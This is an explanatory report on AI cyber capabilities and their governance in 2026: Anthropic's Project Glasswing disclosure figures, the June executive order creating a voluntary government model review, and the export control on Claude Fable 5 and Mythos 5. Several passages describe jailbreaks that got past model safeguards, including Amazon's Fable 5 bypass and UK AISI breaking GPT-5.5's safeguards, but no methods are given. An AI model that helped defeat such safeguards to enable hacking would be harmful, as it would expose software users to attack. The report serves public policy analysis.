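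Open-source projects had a much harder time patching flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share known to be patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number not known to be patched had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

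These counts include flaws found by other Claude models, and they probably overstate the backlog. Maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Still, there is a backlog, mainly because many maintainers are volunteers and take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

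One comparison in the May report counts against the argument that defenders needed Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code. If so, having staff who could change the code mattered more than having the strongest model, at least for more ordinary flaws.

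Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, audited Anthropic's records about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

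This is hard to reconcile with the April figures from Carlini and colleagues, whose human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's larger sample in May was closer to Garrity's result. Of 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62.4% at that level. The May result justifies discounting totals based on the model's own ratings by at least a third. Even after that discount, maintainers had more serious flaws than they could fix.

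Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. That number depends on what attackers would have done with the model in April, when the restriction was meant to keep it from them.

### Three objections

Under Glasswing, a private company decided whose software got checked first. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could have given them an edge over competitors.

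The usual defence is that fixing shared software protects everyone who runs it. This is a good argument for Linux or Firefox, but it doesn't help a regional hospital whose records system comes from a vendor outside the programme. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it justified the choice in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) by estimating that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That leaves open who checks Anthropic's judgement. The company suggested in April that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term, but in the tiers it published in October, Anthropic still made the decisions, with the US government helping to review applications for the highest tier.

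The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. But OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on sale in late April, just over two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's company-network attack test one time fewer than Mythos Preview, too small a difference to mean much. Anthropic did keep some lead, as a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May and Mythos Preview came first on two academic tests of exploit writing. But maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so a rival of roughly similar ability was available well before the first Glasswing deadlines.

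It is fair to reply that GPT-5.5 had safeguards and that defenders mainly needed time before an unprotected model appeared, although UK AISI broke those safeguards in six hours. Anthropic soon came to rely on safeguards too. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop ones strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocked risky cybersecurity work. For about two months, only selected defenders had Anthropic's best model. That was long enough for Mozilla to ship hundreds of fixes but far too short for most volunteer projects.

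The third objection is that the warning was good advertising. Security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. He wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

UK AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the warning as invented, but they measure attacks on networks, and Schneier's claim was about finding flaws. Mozilla's result is more relevant to that claim. However, it compares Mythos Preview only with an older Anthropic model, so the public evidence does not show how far ahead of its rivals Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched bugs. It did publish cryptographic hashes of its reports, which let outsiders confirm later that it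 hadn't altered them. A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, though, so for months readers had to trust the company on that.

Keeping a strong product off the market also costs money, which counts against the marketing theory. The cost would have been lower if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, as some US officials believed, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

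### The White House changes its position

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the administration was still trying to remove the company's products from federal agencies as a supply-chain risk. Nine days later, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how agencies could use the new model. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting at the White House on 17 April, which the White House called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of April officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain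 label.

The administration wanted the model and a say in who else got it. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed giving access to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave security and computing capacity as the reasons. No published order backed the objection, but Anthropic wanted the government to lift a damaging federal label. The company replied that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding more organisations.

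The expansion came five weeks later and was about twice as large as the one officials had opposed. Anthropic said it followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but did not say whether officials had approved the new list or removed anyone from it. The plan grew, so if the officials' objection had an effect, it was probably to delay the expansion and involve them in later decisions about access.

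The White House was meanwhile working on a broader executive order on AI security. President Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, a few hours after Anthropic announced its expansion, according to CyberScoop.

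## The June 2026 executive order and its voluntary 30-day review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review that gives the government access to frontier models before selected defenders get it. This follows a similar pattern to Anthropic's release in April, when the company let selected defenders use its best hacking model before the public could. The review, in section 3, has drawn most of the attention, but more of the order's text is about protecting computer networks, and that part explains much about the review.

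### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. CISA protects civilian federal networks and is separate from CAISI. The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models.

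A model that does well enough on the classified tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the tests or the passing score. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing pathogens would fall outside them. This is a real gap, but it fits the remedy, because early access helps defenders who can patch the flaws they find, and biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software.

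There are decent reasons to classify the tests. Developers who knew the tasks could train models on them, which would make the scores meaningless, and the tasks might reveal to foreign intelligence services what the NSA finds difficult. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned that developers might not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public would get no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the process as one "against which industry may assess their models". Yet most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, as the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* points out, so in practice a developer will usually have to ask the government whether its model meets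 the threshold.

Putting the NSA in charge may also discourage foreign developers from taking part. A French company, for instance, would be giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency, and Ropes & Gray expects this could raise security concerns in a developer's home country.

A participating developer first asks whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days and works with them to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic chose its early-access partners itself in April.

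The order requires suitable terms on confidentiality, security and how officials may use the model. It does not list what officials must test, set a deadline for their response, or establish a procedure for handling alarming findings. It also gives developers no way to appeal a designation.

Under section 3(c), the clause that supporters quote most, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This gives developers limited protection, because officials keep every power they have under other laws, as section 5 of the order confirms. Section 5 also rules out lawsuits to enforce the order. A company facing an export restriction therefore could not defeat the restriction in court by citing section 3(c).

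### What the 30 days come before

In the White House text of the order, the government's 30-day review comes before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which happens before public release. Many reports instead count the 30 days back from public release. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, for example, describes vetting "for up to 30 days before their public release".

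| Stage | Who has the model | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The developer, while officials decide whether the model is covered | None |
| Government access | The developer and federal officials | Up to 30 days |
| Early access | Trusted partners as well | None |
| General release | Anyone the developer chooses | None |

The 30 days are therefore a poor guide to how long a release might take. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then copied Anthropic's spring schedule, in which selected defenders had the best model for about two months, the public would get the model about three months after the government did. Another developer might give its partners only a few days of early access. It is unclear what would mark the end of the 30 days if a developer wanted no partner stage.

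The word "other" suggests that the order counts the government as a trusted partner, and as the first to get access. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to get the framework released, calls the government's access "exclusive". The order doesn't use that word, but it can naturally be read that way. On that reading, a foreign testing body such as UK AISI would have to wait for access, which could explain why the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from British testers. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists sharing with foreign governments among the matters that nobody outside the process can settle.

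### A cyber-defence measure

Section 2 orders faster work to defend military, intelligence and civilian government networks. CISA had 30 days to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory for civilian federal agencies but don't bind AI developers. The same subsection directs CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

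Officials thus want both to examine covered models and to give others access to them. This partly addresses a complaint about Glasswing, which left out regional hospitals that depended on outside software vendors. But access alone won't help those hospitals much. A small hospital with someone to run a model can use it to look for mistakes in its own set-up, but only the vendor can fix the records system.

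The order's other defensive tool is a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Several companies may use capable models to scan the same open-source program and each report the same bug, leaving a volunteer maintainer to sort out the duplicates. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning, check that each flaw is real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with volunteers from industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that, according to the launch announcement, the programme was already ranking flaws from several industries. The announcement named no participating companies.

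Ranking should help maintainers, because a short list of urgent bugs is easier to deal with than thousands of unsorted reports. But the shortage under Glasswing was of people to write patches. The order also calls for finding grant money, but for applicants developing AI tools for "vulnerability detection", which was already going quickly.

Companies also need to know that reporting a flaw won't get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and its latest extension ran to 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House passed a funding bill that left them out. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check that the law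 covers what they share, even while it is in force, because someone might later subpoena the data.

Another reason for companies to be careful is that a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any intelligence service, including the NSA. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse and collects intelligence from foreign systems. The order contains no rule on whether agencies may exploit the flaws they learn about.

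### From 90 days to 30

Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans by the end of April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, citing the *New York Times*, that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The signed order follows that approach. The White House cyber office was working on a stricter framework that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, but the signed order has no such requirement.

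The president dropped an earlier version of the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14 days.

Much of the pressure to change the draft came from the president. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* attributes his refusal in May to a belief that the draft was too regulatory. It reports that the signed text was almost identical to a leaked copy of the draft, apart from the cut to 30 days, which it calls a very small concession. It counts the order as a loss for the faction around David Sacks, which favoured faster development with fewer checks.

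The review period fell from 90 days to 30, giving the companies that wanted 14 days most of the reduction they sought. Those who objected to government review in principle got much less, because the order kept the NSA's tests, the early access and the joint choice of partners. The shorter period also gives testers less time to find problems.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, staff from those companies, Microsoft and others went to the White House to go over the finished text (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that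 smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the administration's conversations.

The tests and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). An unnamed official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials told companies to expect a public event promoting the framework later in August. When Conner wrote about the framework on 13 October, its text was still unpublished.

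The public knows about the framework's contents mainly from people who attended the briefings. Several of them told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". If this account is right, the framework differs from the order, which has a measured threshold for hacking and makes no exception for open models. Excluding open models would narrow the order's scope, though "national security risks" could widen it, for instance to biology. A company approaching the frontier can't tell from these criteria whether its next model will be covered.

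On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the documents' release by the end of the month. It wants the text, the names of participants and the criteria for early access to a model, but not the classified tests.

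Eight days later, 28 organisations wrote to the president with a similar request. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules on AI, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they did not accept withholding the standards, the structure or how the process works.

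Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reproduces a statement in which the group's president, Brad Carson, compared the framework to banking rules and argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is a good one because bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, while the capital rules are public. The White House could similarly publish the steps, time limits and participants while keeping the test tasks and scores classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* mentions that the White House has defended secrecy for aspects of the evaluation. That is reasonable for the tests, but it doesn't explain why the rest must stay private.

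### The one confirmed review

The clearest known case since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the review a "productive process". He told Axios that taking part was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

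Astra was an obvious candidate for the review because it was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking under its own safety rules, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. On 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access "in the coming days", with the strongest hacking capabilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

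Officials and supporters describe the framework as a partnership, in contrast to what the White House fact sheet calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The release of Astra partly supports that description. OpenAI brought its most dangerous model to the government, officials examined it, and customers got it soon afterwards. Nobody has reported that the government forced a delay. OpenAI had slowed the release itself to add safety tests, so the review may have added little or no time.

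The case is still weak evidence that the review improves security. Altman did not say how long it took, what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. The company also had reason to be polite, since Altman gave the interview around the time he appeared at a conference with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's models in June. A harder test of the partnership would be a case where officials found a serious problem and the company disagreed about how to fix it.

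Other models may have gone through the framework without an announcement. In September an unnamed senior official said that American agencies tested "every new frontier model" before foreign partners did, which would include the models OpenAI and Anthropic launched that month. The official gave no results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which critics often cite, isn't an example of a review under the framework, because the company limited its release at the government's request in June, before the framework existed.

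### Whether the framework favours large companies

The 28 organisations argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market and let them capture their own regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the same worry. The worry is understandable, because three leading developers reviewed the draft while most of their smaller competitors had to rely on press reports.

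The direct burden of the review, however, falls on the large companies. They have to hand over their best models and perhaps wait 30 days, while a small developer whose models are well behind the frontier has nothing to submit. Open-weight developers are exempt. If the review causes long delays, it could help small and open-weight developers catch up.

The complaint is stronger for a company close to the frontier that sells a closed model, because it can't tell whether the framework applies to it or how much time to allow. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that such companies may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it. That would be bad for both security and competition.

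The review could also favour some customers over others, because a security company that becomes a trusted partner sees the next model weeks before its competitors do. Choosing trusted partners therefore means picking winners, at least for a while, although the fact sheet promises that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and critics have so far shown only that favouritism is possible. A published list of partners would make it much easier to rule out.

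### The exemption for open-weight models

Three people familiar with the policy said the vetting would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). So this criticism is accurate, though officials said at the meeting on 4 August that they were considering extending the vetting to open models (Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

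There is a practical case for exempting open models. In August the best ones were still less capable than the best closed models, and many came from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. A review that applied only to American open models would delay them but not their Chinese competitors. Officials can also test an open-weight model before release if its developer signs a separate agreement with CAISI.

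Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. If open models stay less than a year behind closed ones, then by September 2027 they will have the abilities that made Astra worth reviewing.

The exemption also gives developers that want to avoid the review an incentive to publish their models' weights. Companies that make their money by selling access are unlikely to give away a top model for that reason. Still, the rule is lightest for open-weight models, where mistakes are hardest to correct, and that becomes a bigger problem as these models improve.

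### Whether a developer can refuse

Critics with different politics say the framework is compulsory in practice. In June, a Foundation for American Innovation post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), argued that the order was really setting up involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached a similar view in August. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also quotes his prediction.

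White House officials reject this. Decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies", one of them told Axios in July. Just Security adds that the administration could not impose a mandatory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is probably right about a formal permit, but it protects companies less against an informal request, because there may be no rule for a court to strike down. The Commerce Department relied on a different power when it restricted Anthropic's models, ten days after the president signed the order.

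The critics' best evidence, the restriction on Anthropic's models and the request over GPT-5.6, dates from June, before the framework existed. It shows what this administration is willing to do when a release worries it, but not how the framework operates. Later reports that officials held back unreleased models would support the critics' case more if it were clear that officials had used the framework to do so.

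No company is publicly known to have declined a review since August and then released a covered model anyway. When Meta was slow to sign a CAISI testing agreement, as Hale reported in June, it faced public urging but no ban. CAISI's agreements are separate from the framework, though, so Meta's case offers little evidence of what would happen to a company that kept a model like Astra from the government.

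Companies might come to feel bound by the review even if officials never threaten them. Ropes & Gray notes that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. If a developer skipped the review and criminals then used its model to shut down a hospital network, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the company hadn't done what its main competitors did. The legal risk of skipping the review grows with each developer that joins, and section 3(c) does not reduce it.

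## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump issued his order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models without a licence. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The department withdrew the restriction after 18 days, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

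### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

US officials were familiar with Fable 5 before the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among those who tried to break its safeguards before launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government had also approved the release.

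Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

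On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Herrera and Nolan describe a 90-minute deadline that came without earlier warning. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a senior White House official who gave Politico a different account, of "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but officials didn't accept this.

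Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to a foreign person "wherever located". Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties. The restriction had no end date, and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

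The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched the models off for everyone. Users abroad were angry at how easily this had happened. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were studying or testing because a foreign government had turned it off.

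### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer could meet that demand, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would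 reach unauthorized users.

The version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they could check a list of about a hundred institutions but not the general public. Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

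He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose supposed inadequacy was the reason for the order.

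The withdrawal came with conditions. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which credits Anthropic with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government" and refers to further things the company had agreed to do. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them test both.
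- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic had been giving government testers access to unreleased models for nearly two years, so the first commitment mostly extends an existing practice. The duty to report jailbreaks is a bigger change, because officials will regularly learn of the problem that had led them to act. All four commitments are promises, and Anthropic described no penalty for breaking them. But the company negotiated while its best products were off the market, so the commitments are poor evidence of what a developer would agree to without that pressure.

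### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council, gave the fullest version of the government's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials imposed the export control "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused their request, and wanted to lift it once the company had patched the jailbreak. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable could not be serious. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

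Anthropic agreed that a bypass existed but said it exposed nothing dangerous. The demonstration it saw had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. After a fuller review, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. It then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

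About 80 security executives and researchers, some from Nvidia and Adobe, took Anthropic's side in an open letter. They wrote that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

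Part of the confusion comes from how Anthropic's filters work. They block many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous requests that look ordinary are less likely to get through. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user can therefore get a response that the filters should have blocked without gaining anything useful for an attack. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. But a Treasury official who hears that someone has jailbroken a model related to Mythos might reasonably imagine something much worse.

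Anthropic is more convincing than the officials about the finding. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it named the models it tested, and officials have published no results that contradict it. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denies China very little. The officials' stronger argument is that someone with months might find a large gap, since Amazon's researchers found a small one in less than three days. Anthropic itself expected testers to eventually discover a universal jailbreak, though nobody had by 30 June.

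Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem also depends on the deadline. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, or even in an afternoon. Anthropic's practical choice that Friday was whether to withdraw Fable 5 until a fix was ready, and it left the model on sale.

Hoefer describes two standards that a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary much that other tools don't. Anthropic's defence depends on this standard. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous skill justifies control even if rival models have it too. The capability-based standard is easier to administer, because officials only need to test one model rather than track every model in the world. It also lets them act without waiting for proof that may come only after the skill has spread too far to contain. But almost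 every frontier model has some sensitive skill, so the standard would justify restricting nearly all of them. The Commerce Department restricted one company's models without saying which standard it was using.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's results, the Amazon finding would score low on the first factor. A scale written by developers may be too lenient, but an agreed scale would at least have required officials to say how severe they thought the jailbreak was.

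### Other reasons officials gave

A jailbreak of Fable 5 can't fully explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, who didn't need to jailbreak it to get help with hacking.

Concern about who those partners were explains this better. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the *Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

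Semafor, citing one unnamed person, also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave another explanation, saying the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. That would be a reason for delay even if the model's safeguards were perfect. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak or remove a partner, but it could do little about the government's networks. To work out how to get the restriction lifted, the company needed to know which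 of these concerns had caused it.

### How the order worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design of a chip-making machine.

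Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. The bureau can act faster by sending a private "is informed" letter to a single company, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China. Those letters often came before public rules. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

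Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that can write exploits would clearly interest those services, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk has a factual basis. But the law firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide rule. The risk of use by Russian military intelligence does not readily explain why a programmer in Canada should need a licence.

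The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and isn't limited to particular countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The same section contains an interagency and public-notice process for identifying such technologies, and it is unclear how an interim control imposed by private letter fits with that process.

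The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents, but it covers foreign staff on temporary visas. Under the letter, a British engineer on such a visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a licence to work on the model, even if she had helped build it.

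### Whether using a model is an export

Export law fits model weights well, but Anthropic keeps its weights on its servers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would therefore affect only staff with access to them, and could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

When an ordinary customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back text. The customer never sees the weights or the source code, so to justify the order, Commerce has to treat either the use of the model or its answer as an export of technology.

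Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that using a model is enough to count as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

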